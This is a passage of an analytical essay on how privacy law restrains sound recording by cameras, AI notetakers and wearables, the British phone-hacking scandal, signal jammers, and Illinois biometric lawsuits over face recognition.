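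The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, promotes the use of sound in security systems in its primer *Safe and Sound* (2021), which includes a chapter on legal and privacy questions. Lake (2022), in *Security systems need to hear and be heard*, urges customers to include sound in every system but concedes that privacy concerns have probably held it back. A contributor to Security Magazine complains that firms avoid sound because they misunderstand the law. Lake works for an intercom maker, and people who sell audio equipment would rather blame the law than weak demand. But they also have an interest in making the legal risk look small, and Lake still recommends warning signs and legal advice.

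SecurityInfoWatch's *Breaking the Silence* reports that the most common question installers and executives ask about sound monitoring is whether it is legal. In *Manager Using Cameras To Listen To Employees*, a discussion on the forum of the surveillance research firm IPVM, an installer asked what to do about a manager who was listening to staff through the cameras. One reply said that the owners should disable the sound at once or tell everyone if the staff did not know. Seyfarth's *Workplace Recordings and Eavesdropping* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that even accidental recordings at work can be felonies under state law.

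Most businesses probably ask an installer or a lawyer whether they may record sound, learn that it depends on the state and the room, and leave the setting alone, without ever estimating their chance of being sued. A rule that takes legal advice to apply may deter cautious firms from conduct it allows.

### Where recording sound became normal

There seems to be no published count of how many surveillance cameras record sound. The best indication is a 2025 trade guide from SecurityInfoWatch, which describes growing demand for microphones and many installers considering sound for the first time. Its author benefits from giving that impression, but if it is accurate, many installers were fitting silent systems until recently.

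Wi-Fi cameras with microphones, however, became standard in homes. Lake retells a California case that shows the difference. A security camera filmed a shooting in a grocery store's car park, and a nearby doorbell camera picked up the gunshot. Police used the time stamps to synchronise the recordings, and a judge admitted the result as evidence. A doorbell camera is in plain view, and its owner often takes part in the conversations it records. The owner also has much less to lose from a lawsuit than a grocery chain, which records thousands of strangers and can pay damages.

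Police body cameras are the clearest case of recorded sound becoming normal in public life. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 47% of general-purpose American police agencies had acquired them by 2016, including about 80% of the largest. One-party rules usually allow the recording because the officer wearing the camera takes part in the conversation. All-party states had to accommodate it. Pennsylvania, for instance, amended its wiretap law in 2017 to let officers use body cameras more freely, including inside homes. Police departments wanted the recordings as evidence and many of their critics wanted them as a check on the police, whereas private shops that want microphones have no comparable coalition behind them.

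### Do phones listen in secret?

Most American adults carry an internet-connected microphone, and many suspect that apps use it to choose advertisements. In 2018 Elleen Pan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested for this in *Panoptispy*. They collected 17,260 Android apps from Google's store and three Chinese app stores, and checked the code for access to the camera and microphone. They then ran about 9,000 of the apps on real phones, using software that tapped the screen automatically, and searched the outgoing traffic for sound, pictures and video.

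The study found no app that secretly uploaded sound, but it did find apps that shared images in ways users would not expect, and code from outside companies that recorded the phone's screen. The food-delivery app GoPuff, for example, sent video of users' activity in the app to an analytics company. The method could evidently catch covert uploads, which makes the negative result for sound more persuasive.

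The study's random tapping did not imitate a person who logs in and uses an app for months. The researchers also looked only for media files, so they would have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. That design was unusual in 2018, but on-device transcription has since become routine, so a repeat of the study would have to search for text as well. In a smaller experiment in 2019, the security firm Wandera played pet-food advertisements near an iPhone and a Samsung phone for half an hour a day over three days. No related advertisements appeared on the phones, and they sent far less data than they did when a voice assistant was in use.

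These results suggest that ordinary apps rarely eavesdropped, but they can't show that the law was the reason. Apps need permission to use the microphone, and constant recording drains the battery. Advertisers can learn a lot from searches, purchases and location, so covert listening may be of little use to them. The rarity of eavesdropping by apps is therefore weaker evidence of legal suppression than the lack of sound recording by cameras.

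### Searchable speech

Until recently a recording was only useful to someone with time to listen to it. A shop with ten microphones, open twelve hours a day, would record 120 hours of sound daily, and listening to it all would take fifteen people working eight-hour shifts. Software can now transcribe all of it, search for a phrase and summarise the rest at little cost. This raises the gain B for anyone who owns a recording. AI companies now gain too, because conversations are useful for training their models.

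Most of the resulting disputes so far concern telephone calls and online meetings. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three. In one, a woman telephoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound AI. She alleges that it transcribed the call as she spoke, collected her name and card details, and kept the information to improve SoundHound's models. A notice told her that the call would be recorded, but she argues that it did not tell her another company would use the call for its own purposes.

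She sued under three sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 prohibits intercepting a communication in transit, Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and Section 632.7 applies a similar rule to calls on mobile and cordless phones. The Section 631 claim depends partly on whether SoundHound is a separate listener or merely the restaurant's equipment. Her lawyers cite as evidence the company's privacy policy, which discloses that it uses conversations to improve its services and shares some information with data partners.

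AI notetakers raise the same question in meetings. Otter.ai's assistant joins a video call as a visible participant. In August 2025 a California man without an Otter account brought a proposed class action against the company, alleging that it had recorded him without his consent and used such recordings for training. Granola adds no visible participant to the call. It allegedly captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, and the plaintiff suing the company claims it advertises this invisibility as an advantage. Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat or put a watermark on the video, but only if the customer turns those features on.

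The Granola suit also tests the federal one-party rule. The customer who runs the software has consented, which would normally be enough under Title III. But that consent does not count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or tort, and the plaintiff argues that breaking California's privacy law qualifies. If courts agree, violating an all-party state's rule could become the basis for a federal claim. Defendants have won some early rulings. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over Google's use of Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the software accessed. They have since amended their complaint.

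### Glasses and watches

Smart glasses and watches record whoever is nearby, including people who have no dealings with the wearer. Plaintiffs sued Meta over its glasses in California in March 2026, after two Swedish newspapers reported that contract workers in Kenya had reviewed footage of people undressing and using the bathroom. *Feeding the beast* (Hong, 2026) reports that on August 31 the plaintiffs added a claim on behalf of bystanders. They argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the recording. Meta disputes the allegations and points out that a light comes on when the camera is recording.

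More than 70 users are now suing, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026), which cites the *Los Angeles Times*. In Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, an owner alleges that the glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words. Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, reports that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, which would leave companies like Meta paying more of any judgement themselves. The complaints that have attracted the most attention are about pictures, and Hong reports that people now call the devices "perv glasses". This is consistent with Thompson's view that the camera is more intrusive than the microphone, although federal wiretap law restricts only the microphone.

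Apple's newest watches have a feature called Live Rewind, which listens continuously and produces a transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech when the wearer presses a button twice. Siri Recap listens throughout the day, or at chosen times and places, and produces summaries. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a model on the watch detects speech and sends condensed text to Apple's cloud, without giving people nearby any cue. Apple bars users under 18 from the features.

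The reporter Joseph Cox wore one of the watches to a café. His follow-up article, *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026), reports that Siri Recap captured conversations between strangers, including the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. It also picked up parts of a telephone call in another room. New Hampshire is on SafeWise's all-party list, and its justice department said in December 2026 that it was actively reviewing the technology and had contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond to Cox. The features were available in test versions of Apple's software, and Apple had given no firm date for a wider release.

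The café conversations raise a problem under the weaker federal rule as well as the stricter state ones, because the wearer took no part in them and so no party had consented. Apple might answer that it keeps a summary instead of a recording, but Title III defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication through a device, and a summary contains at least some of the contents. A better defence may be that people at the next table can't reasonably expect privacy, though that would be harder to argue for the telephone call in another room.

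The statute protects speakers only when they are justified in expecting privacy, and that expectation becomes harder to justify as recording watches become common in cafés. The spread of wearable devices could therefore narrow the statute's protection without any legislature changing the law. Most other bans do not have this weakness. A speed limit, for example, applies no matter how many people are speeding.

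### Flock's microphones

Microphones in public places have met more resistance. Flock Safety, best known for cameras that read number plates, also sells police forces microphones that detect gunshots. In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the company was adding "distress detection", which would listen for human voices. Flock's advertising at first mentioned screaming, but the company later changed the word to "distress". In July 2026 Flock announced that it had removed the feature after "careful consideration and community consultation".

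The foundation's Matthew Guariglia, in a post republished by Techdirt, argued that the feature would have broken eavesdropping laws in several states. In its quoted explanation, Flock mentioned consultation but not the law. Public pressure may therefore have been the main cause, and legal risk may have made the company more responsive to it. The gunshot microphones are still in place and also listen for fireworks and illegal street racing displays. Distress detection is still on sale elsewhere. Axis, a large camera maker, describes in its *Solution overview* software that detects screams or shouts up to ten metres away and can alert security staff. Software can detect a scream without recording words, and a system that only measures the sound may fall outside the wiretap laws.

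### Attempts to narrow California's statute

Businesses have also tried to change the law. In June 2025 the California Senate unanimously passed Senate Bill 690, which would have exempted recording and interception for a "commercial business purpose" from the state's 1967 privacy act. Its supporters were mainly worried about the many suits under the act over website chat boxes and tracking tools, but SoundHound and Granola could probably have relied on the exemption too.

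The Assembly did not pass the bill that year, and it appears never to have become law. When the lawyers Bleicher and Landis wrote in October 2026, plaintiffs were still suing under the same sections, and the lawyers' account of those sections included no business exemption. The Senate vote shows that such an exemption can meet little opposition when legislators see it as relief from nuisance suits, even though it would also cover companies that record bystanders.

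### Is the restraint holding?

The law still mostly suppresses sound recording by microphones attached to buildings. Manufacturers leave sound off, installers ask whether recording it is legal, and Flock withdrew a feature that listened for voices. But many of the cameras already contain microphones, which could be turned on remotely if policy changed. Growing demand and cheap transcription make that more likely.

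The law now restrains the recording of meetings and telephone calls less than it did. Most states have always let a participant record without the others' consent, and AI has given participants a much better reason to do it. The main obstacle is now the states that require everyone's consent, and California's courts will probably decide how strong that obstacle is. Wearables are the most serious threat to the remaining restraint, because Apple and Meta have the money to defend lawsuits and enough customers to make recording seem ordinary. But both companies are also large and easy to sue, unlike the private detectives of the 1950s.

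The clearest sign that the restraint on wearables had ended would be a wide release of Siri Recap with no consent feature, followed by a year or two in which New Hampshire and the other all-party-consent states did nothing. A court ruling that people in cafés can no longer expect privacy from a stranger's watch would also end the restraint, and would be harder to reverse. For shops, the equivalent would be a large camera maker shipping its business cameras with sound recording turned on, or a national chain openly searching transcripts of what customers say in its aisles. A few hidden recorders, or another city hall with microphones, would count only as residual use.

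## Whether breaches are noticed and traced

A person who breaks a ban is penalized only if somebody notices the breach, somebody works out who did it, and somebody with the power to act does so. In the decision model, p is the chance of being penalized, so it is zero if any of these steps always fails. Everyone who answers a robocall notices it, but robocallers usually escape because few people can tell who placed the call. Wiretappers often escaped under the 1934 Act because nobody acted against them, and Dash found only one federal trial.

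British newspapers that listened to other people's voicemail avoided being caught at every stage. The practice was cheap, already a crime, and very hard for victims to notice. Police, Parliament, a public inquiry and several courts have since documented how it went on for so long.

### An invisible crime

Phone hacking, as the press called it, meant listening to people's voicemail rather than their live calls. According to a 2015 High Court judgment published by The National Archives, mobile customers could collect their messages by ringing in from an outside line, and only a PIN protected them. Some companies issued default PINs, and many customers never changed them. Where a customer had chosen a PIN, a hacker could try to get it reset. Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator working for the Sunday tabloid *News of the World*, did this at O2. The company found recordings of him ringing its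 customer service line, claiming to be a colleague and having one victim's PIN returned to the default.

Under a 2000 statute, interception carried up to two years in prison, but it was still routine at the *Daily Mirror*, the *Sunday Mirror* and *The People*. Their publisher's journalists began hacking phones in 1996 and did it habitually from 1998, according to the judge in a later civil case (Fancourt, 2023, *Duke of Sussex v MGN Judgment Press Summary*).

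A voicemail that a hacker had heard appeared as old instead of new, which few people would find suspicious. Victims noticed their secrets in print but often suspected the wrong people. *Mirror publisher to pay 'substantial' damages to model over alleged phone hacking* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the model Paul Sculfor blamed his father and close friends for leaking to the Mirror titles. He did not speak to anyone who believed they had been hacked until 2020, more than a decade after the articles appeared. *Phone Hacking*, a chapter in the report of the Leveson Inquiry, the public inquiry into the press, records that Vodafone and O2 told police they had not realised anyone could listen to a customer's messages undetected.

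Journalists who hacked phones also left few traces. They did not keep the recordings, they often called from prepaid phones, and emails were destroyed, according to the Court of Appeal's *MGN v Gulati & Ors* (2015). The trial judge accepted that nobody could say how extensive the hacking had been.

### The 2006 arrests

The first people to raise the alarm were unusually well placed to do so. In November 2005 the *News of the World* ran a story about Prince William's knee injury, and royal aides suspected that someone was listening to their voicemails. The Royal Household had its own Metropolitan Police protection officers, and the force's anti-terrorism branch took the case because of the risk to the family's safety.

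By the end of January 2006, detectives and Vodafone's engineers had found that outside numbers were calling one royal aide's voicemail, and had traced one of them to the home of Clive Goodman, royal editor of the News of the World. His landline had called two aides' voicemail numbers 252 times in 15 months. Prosecutors advised, provisionally, that the offence might require proof that the hacker had heard a message before its intended recipient. The aides therefore agreed to check their messages only twice a day, at set times, for about three weeks. Police compared those times with a diagnostic log, which Vodafone kept for a couple of weeks at most, and identified four cases in which a message had been intercepted before the aide heard it.

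The method worked, but a specialist unit needed eight months and the victims' help to catch two men. Police arrested Goodman and Mulcaire in August 2006. In January 2007 a court sentenced Goodman to four months in prison and Mulcaire to six.

### Why the investigation stopped at two men

The senior detective had written in April 2006 that the practice was "probably quite widespread", but his superiors kept the case narrow. The branch had 72 counter-terrorism operations running that June, and a longer secret inquiry would have left known victims exposed. Detectives also wanted a simple case that would spare the royal family from testifying.

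Leveson found that fear of offending News International, the newspaper's owner, did not influence prosecutors' early reading of the law. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee were harsher about the investigation as a whole. They deplored the company's attempt to "deliberately thwart" it and said police had set aside a huge amount of material that could have identified other culprits and victims (UK Parliament, *MPs publish report on unauthorised tapping or hacking of mobile communications*, 2011).

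The pressure of terrorism work is a good reason for the narrow scope of the 2006 case, but a weaker one for leaving Mulcaire's papers alone after he had gone to prison. In July 2009 *The Guardian* revealed that News International had paid more than £1 million to settle hacking cases. Assistant Commissioner John Yates reviewed the matter and announced that no further investigation was needed. He later called his review "very poor". According to *The Independent*, the Leveson report described his public statements that there were few victims as "wholly inaccurate".

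Most victims still did not know they had been hacked. Police had expected the phone companies to warn many of them, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Unauthorised tapping into or hacking of mobile communications* (2011) found that this plan failed almost immediately. O2 asked whether telling its customers would harm the case, got clearance within about ten days and contacted them. Vodafone sent a general reminder about voicemail security, and Orange and T-Mobile did not contact the customers affected. Each of the three companies had identified about 40 people. Victims who don't know they were hacked can't complain or sue, so the failure to tell them removed the most likely source of new evidence.

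### The disclosures of 2011

Private lawsuits reopened the case. Claimants demanded the papers that police had seized from Mulcaire, and lawyers for the actor Sienna Miller found notes suggesting that an assistant editor, Ian Edmondson, had ordered the hacking of her phone. The newspaper suspended him in January 2011, and the police opened a new inquiry, Operation Weeting. In July the press reported that Mulcaire might have hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a 13-year-old girl murdered in 2002. Within two weeks News International had closed the *News of the World*, the government had promised the inquiry that Leveson later led, and Yates and the head of the Metropolitan Police had resigned.

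Estimates of the number of victims depend on what is counted. The committee added up the names, landlines and mobile numbers in Mulcaire's papers and got as many as 12,800 people, with some overlap. Police had told only 170 of them by July 2011. They later counted 4,375 names linked to telephone numbers and thought 829 of them were likely victims, according to Full Fact's *Leveson Report*. The surviving call records cover only 18 months and show calls from Mulcaire, Goodman and the newspaper's office to about 400 voicemail numbers. These figures all concern the *News of the World* and exclude victims of the Mirror titles.

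### Convictions and costs

Inforrm's *CPS announces no further phone hacking prosecutions against News Group* (2015) reports that by December 2015 prosecutors had taken twelve people to court and nine had been convicted. Seven of the nine had been journalists at the *News of the World*, including its former editor Andy Coulson, according to BBC News' *Phone hacking*. The Metropolitan Police had spent £41.3 million, according to IBTimes UK.

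Prosecutors dropped the cases against ten people from the Mirror group, although the company had admitted in a civil court to hacking. Its journalists commonly used one another's telephones, so prosecutors couldn't tell from the call records who had dialled. News Group Newspapers, the publisher of the *News of the World*, was not charged either. To convict a company, prosecutors had to show that one of the people who controlled it was involved, and Coulson was not a director.

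Civil claims cost the publishers far more. News Group had settled over 1,300 claims by January 2025 at a cost of around £1.2 billion, according to Inforrm (2025). That total covers much more than compensation. Press Gazette (2021) broke down the costs for the first ten years, which came to just over £1 billion. Its yearly figures for claimants' damages and legal fees add up to about £182 million. The year to mid-2012 accounts for £467 million, including the written-off value of the closed newspaper, its estimated lost sales and a £45 million fee for abandoning a takeover.

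The bills are now much smaller. News Group's latest accounts include a £7.4 million charge for damages and legal fees in the year to June 2025, according to Left Foot Forward's *Losses at the Sun grow to £53m amid legal fees and damages* (2026). The Mirror's owner estimated in 2021 that its costs could reach £106.5 million, and it was still settling claims in July 2026, when it agreed to pay Sculfor.

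Claims have become harder to win over time. Fancourt found unlawful information gathering behind nine articles about the actor Nikki Sanderson but dismissed her case because she could reasonably have discovered her claim more than six years before she sued. Four of the five test cases against the Mirror group in 2026 failed for similar reasons. In July 2026 Prince Harry, Elton John and five others lost all 97 of their claims against the publisher of the *Daily Mail*. The judge found too little evidence and thought the stories might have come from legitimate sources, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Prince Harry and 6 others must pay initial $13M over failed invasion* (2026). The claimants owe an initial £9.5 million in legal costs.

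### What ended it

The criminal law had failed to stop phone hacking for years, so its existence can't explain the later, partial decline. The phone companies' security changes are a better candidate. After the 2006 investigation, O2 blocked remote access to voicemail for customers without a personal PIN, and Vodafone began sending new PINs only to the customer's own handset. But Fancourt found that hacking at the Mirror titles remained extensive from 2006 to 2011, though less habitual and "more controlled", and that some continued even during the Leveson Inquiry. The arrests and the technical changes came at about the same time, and either could have caused the decline.

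Compensation came too late to have ended phone hacking. News Group's accounts to July 2011 include a charge of only £24 million for claimants, and most of the money was paid after the newspaper closed. The disclosures of 2011 fit the timing best. They caused a public outrage that led News Group to close the newspaper, though it was profitable, and police to assign some 90 officers and staff to the case. People also began sending texts instead of leaving voicemail, which would have made hacking less rewarding whatever the police did. Publicity probably ended the practice in the newsrooms, and the fear of more claims has helped keep it from returning. Publicity was so effective partly because hacking was already a crime, so police could make arrests as soon as they decided to investigate.

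### Jammers, which give themselves away

United States federal law bans selling or using signal jammers, which have to transmit a detectable signal to work. A GPS jammer transmits noise on the frequency that navigation satellites use and drowns out their faint signals. Small ones plug into a car's power socket and cost well under $100. Drivers use them mostly to stop an employer from tracking a vehicle. Other models block mobile phones or police radio.

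The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, locates illegal transmitters by direction finding. An agent turns a directional antenna until the signal is strongest, which gives a bearing, and bearings from two places cross at the source. The method works well on a fixed transmitter, but a jammer in a passing truck may be gone before anyone takes a second bearing, so agents have to wait for it to come back. In late 2009 engineers at Newark airport in New Jersey noticed brief daily faults in a satellite landing aid, and investigators took months to trace them to a truck on the nearby motorway.

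In August 2012 another GPS jammer caused interference at Newark airport. An FCC agent traced the signal to a pickup truck, whose driver admitted that he was using the jammer to hide his location from his employer. The agency proposed a fine of $31,875, which it had reduced because he handed over the device. In Florida, a commuter who disliked other drivers' phone calls jammed them on his way to work. He did this for up to two years before a mobile company noticed that its towers kept failing at rush hour. The FCC fined him $48,000.

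In all of these cases, the jammer affected somebody who had sensitive equipment and a reason to investigate. Other motorists would probably have lost their navigation for a few seconds and blamed their own device. Only people who monitor the airwaves can recognize a jammer, and nobody monitors them on most roads.

Where researchers have monitored for them in Europe, jammers have turned out to be common despite the bans. A British project called Sentinel recorded more than 60 jamming incidents in six months at a single site. STRIKE3, a European Union project that ran monitoring stations in more than twenty countries between 2016 and 2019, logged several hundred thousand cases of interference and attributed tens of thousands to jammers. These figures count events rather than devices, since one driver can set off a sensor every working day. The United States has no comparable national count,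 and the fines there are a poor guide to how many people use jammers.

### Certainty and severity

When conduct is hard to detect, legislators usually raise the penalty, but research on crime suggests that raising the chance of being caught deters more. In the decision model the two are equivalent, because a 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 give the same expected liability. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reviewed two decades of economic studies in 2017 and found considerable evidence that more policing reduces crime, but far less that harsher sentences do. The criminologist Daniel Nagin had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, and added that the deterrent effect comes mainly from the chance of being caught, since the evidence that the chance of prison after arrest deters crime is much weaker.

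Most of these studies concern street crime and drink-driving, and a newspaper with lawyers may weigh the risks more carefully than a burglar. But phone hacking fits the pattern. The two-year maximum sentence did not stop the Mirror's journalists from habitually hacking phones. They hacked less after police arrested two people at a rival paper in August 2006, even though the resulting sentences were short. They also became more careful, and the publisher's chief executive and legal director hid the practice from the board, Parliament and the Leveson Inquiry.

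## Who can sue, and who can pay

Private lawsuits reopened the phone-hacking case after the police had closed it, because the victims' lawyers had a strong incentive to keep asking for documents. A *private right of action* lets victims sue without waiting for a prosecutor to take up the case.

On its own, that right is worth little to someone whose face a company has scanned, because courts normally award damages for losses and a scan rarely costs the person any money. *Statutory damages* address this by setting a sum for each breach, say $1,000, which the victim can claim without proving a loss. But nobody would pay a lawyer for several years of work to win $1,000 from a large company.

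Class actions make such claims worth bringing. One or two people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers take a share of what the group recovers. A company that breaks the rule for a million people at $1,000 each could owe $1 billion. If it settles for a tenth of that and the lawyers get 15%, they earn $15 million, enough to pay for years of work. In the decision model, a class action multiplies L by the number of victims, and the prospect of a fee raises p because lawyers look for breaches that the victims would not notice. Fortune (2019) reports that the Chicago firm Edelson has engineers who probe apps and devices for data leaks. Edelson won $3.75 million from a Canadian company whose app-controlled sex toy had secretly recorded how often its owners used it.

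Lawsuits do little against a person acting alone. A man who identifies a woman on a train from a photograph has one victim, so there is no class action and little in fees to attract a lawyer. He may also own nothing that a court could take.

### The Illinois statute

The leading American example is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2008 after a campaign led by the ACLU of Illinois. Pay By Touch, a firm that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, had recently gone bankrupt, and its customers did not know who would get their prints.

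Under the act, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and must get a written release before it starts. According to FindLaw's *§ 20. Right of action*, a victim can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or their actual losses if those are higher.

An employer with a fingerprint time clock can comply with a consent rule by having each worker sign a form. A face search company can't collect signatures from the millions of strangers whose faces it needs, so for face search the rule amounts to a ban.

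The act had little effect until 2015, when lawyers sued Facebook over a feature that scanned photographs and suggested whom to tag. After nearly five years of litigation, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million while denying any wrongdoing, according to *Record Breaking 650 Million Settlement Of Biometric Privacy Lawsuit*, an announcement by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms that brought the case. The class had about 6.9 million members, so the company paid roughly 9% of what it would have owed at $1,000 each. Later settlements included $100 million from Google over its Photos app, $35 million from Snap, and $92 million from TikTok in a case that also involved other laws.

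Apple may face a much larger bill. Its Photos app sorts pictures by the people in them, and a class action alleges that the app makes faceprints (numerical descriptions of a face) without consent. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, put Apple's potential liability at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. Apple admits that it gave no notice and obtained no written consent. It argues that the data belong to the phone's owner and that Apple can't read what it stores in encrypted form.

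*Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected most of that defence on September 30. She held that Apple controls the data it syncs to its own servers because it can lock, move or delete them, even if it can't read them. She removed one of the three classes, whose claim rested only on cropped photographs. She left a jury to decide whether Apple's faceprints count as biometric data, so Apple still has a fair chance of paying nothing.

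### Face search at Google and Facebook

Grouping the photographs on someone's own phone is a much smaller step than naming a stranger. Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* also distinguishes grouping similar faces from identifying whose they are. Google could do both early on. Its former chief executive Eric Schmidt called face recognition the only technology the company had built and then "decided to stop", according to Tech.co's *Mass Facial Recognition Is Horrifying and in Your Future*. Hill told NPR that Schmidt was worried about what a dictator might do with it (Allyn, 2023, *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*). In 2013 Google also barred face recognition apps from Glass, its early smart glasses.

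Schmidt was speaking in 2011, four years before the suit against Facebook. Google's lawyers may have read the Illinois act, but there had been no settlement under it yet, so fear of liability is a poor explanation for that decision.

The Illinois act is a better explanation in Facebook's case. *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a *New York Times* report that the company had a head-mounted prototype in 2017 that could name the people its wearer looked at, and had still not released it six years later. In February 2021 Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's work on smart glasses, told staff that the real question was "whether we will be able to recognize any faces at all". "Legally, the answer might be no", he said, naming the Illinois act as the reason (BuzzFeed News, 2021). He thought the glasses would thrive without the feature but regretted the lost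 opportunities.

Later that year Facebook shut down face recognition on its social network, citing public concern about the technology's place in society. Reason's *Facial Recognition* says two payments very likely also played a part: the $650 million settlement in Illinois and a $5 billion federal fine in 2019 over privacy complaints that included face recognition. Facebook's stated reason was probably at least partly true, even though companies have an obvious motive to present a legal retreat as a matter of principle. Switching the system off in a few places would have removed most of the legal risk, but Facebook switched it off worldwide.

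### Clearview AI and PimEyes

Smaller companies went ahead. By 2016, people in Russia could use a public app to identify strangers from a phone photo, and Fortune (2016) reported that men were using it to track women. Two hackers in Poland developed PimEyes, and a buyer in the country of Georgia took it over in 2021. An Illinois resident who wanted compensation from PimEyes would have to find the company abroad, sue it and then collect the money.

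Clearview AI is based in New York, so plaintiffs could easily sue it. In May 2020, after several had done so under the Illinois act, it told a federal court that it would cancel all non-government accounts. Two years later, its settlement with the ACLU made that largely permanent and also barred sales to Illinois police for five years. Liability thus ended most of Clearview's private business, even though the company had ignored the concerns about reputation that held back its larger rivals.

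It did not compensate many victims. A separate national class action ended in March 2025, when a judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, valued at about $52 million, because the company did not have enough cash to pay. People whose faces Clearview copied will collect more if the company grows. More than twenty state attorneys general had objected to the deal.

Clearview's remaining customers are mostly police forces, and the Illinois act exempts government agencies. Fifteen states have moved to limit or ban some police uses of face recognition, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades*, but those limits do not bind federal agents there.

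### Smart glasses

Meta, formerly Facebook, has returned to the idea Bosworth discussed in 2021. A leaked memo described a feature called Name Tag, which would identify people the wearer looks at and provide information about them. Meta planned to introduce it at a conference for the blind and then release it to everyone, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. The memo acknowledged safety and privacy risks, but said the launch would come in "a dynamic political environment" in which the groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns.

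In April 2026 a coalition of 75 organisations asked Meta to drop its plan to add facial recognition to its smart glasses. In June *WIRED* reported that code for the feature was already in the glasses' companion app, which had been downloaded more than 50 million times, though the feature was switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta removed the code a day later. A spokesman called the work "purely exploratory". By about September Meta had not announced a consumer version, according to virtual.reality.news.

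That month parents from Illinois and California sued Meta, alleging that it took children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train the face recognition software and its image generators. They want $1,000 or $5,000 for each breach. Meta says the suit has no merit. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* explains that the software would turn each face into a faceprint and compare it with others stored on the wearer's phone, in a database that can receive updates from Meta. That design resembles Apple's, and Meta might likewise argue that the phone's owner holds the data. The argument looks weaker when Meta itself can update the database.

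Users and bystanders are also suing over what the glasses record. In October, two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the product was "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of both groups. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that the senators wanted answers by November 25.

### Illinois compared with other states

If liability restrains companies, they should behave differently in states where they are liable, and they often do. When Google's Arts & Culture app began matching selfies to portraits in 2018, the feature was unavailable in Illinois and Texas. Amazon left out the same two states, and the city of Portland, Oregon, when its Ring doorbells began to recognise familiar faces in December 2025. When Meta brought back face recognition in 2024 to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' pictures, it excluded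 Illinois and Texas from the tests. Reputation can't explain these gaps, because the features didn't have a worse reputation in those two states than elsewhere.

Apple is an exception, because it offered its face grouping in Illinois as it did everywhere else. Its lawyers perhaps thought that the act did not cover analysis kept on the phone, and a large possible penalty does not deter a company that believes it is complying.

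Texas shows that a law can pose a credible threat without private suits. Its 2009 law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each breach, but only the attorney general can sue, and none did until 2022, so the law had almost no effect for thirteen years. The first suit was against Meta, which paid $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what the Illinois class action yielded. But enforcement in Texas depended on who held office, whereas in Illinois private individuals could sue regardless.

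None of this explains why Google and Meta have not released a tool for naming strangers in the other 48 states. The Illinois act may be part of the reason, because a photograph taken in Ohio can show a visitor from Chicago, and software can't detect that before scanning the face. The act therefore creates some legal risk for the product everywhere. But Meta's memo discusses critics, and the company withdrew its code after a news story, months before the parents sued. Reputation has probably done more than liability to hold back the naming of strangers, though liability accounts for most of the difference between states.

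Concern for reputation looks like the less durable of the two restraints, since Meta was planning to wait until its critics were distracted. It may also depend on no respectable company going first. Allyn compares face search with chatbots, which large companies developed for years without releasing until OpenAI, then a much smaller firm, released ChatGPT. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog thinks that large companies' reluctance, despite the money to be made, shows how harmful the technology is. He wants the federal government to regulate or even ban the tools before they spread.

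### Objections to private enforcement

Critics say such laws mainly enrich lawyers. In the Facebook case, the judge awarded the lawyers $97.5 million, while Illinois residents who filed a claim received $397 each, and fewer than a quarter of the class filed one. But deterrence depends on how much the company pays, and the fee induced lawyers to spend five years on the case. A more serious problem is that lawyers choose defendants who can pay, and these are not necessarily the ones who do the most harm. Lawyers have more reason to sue an employer with a fingerprint clock than a foreign website that helps stalkers.

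Many of the suits have been about fingerprint time clocks, and the plaintiffs often couldn't show any harm. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they didn't have to, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass. Defenders of the law reply that people can't replace a face or fingerprint after a leak, and that the harm may come years later and be impossible to trace. Employers could also have avoided the suits with a one-page form.

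The reply is harder to defend for the sums that followed. In 2023 the same court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan was a separate breach. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. Reginald Clay, who sued the Union Pacific railway, alleged about 1,500 scans of his fingerprints, worth up to $7.5 million to him alone, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

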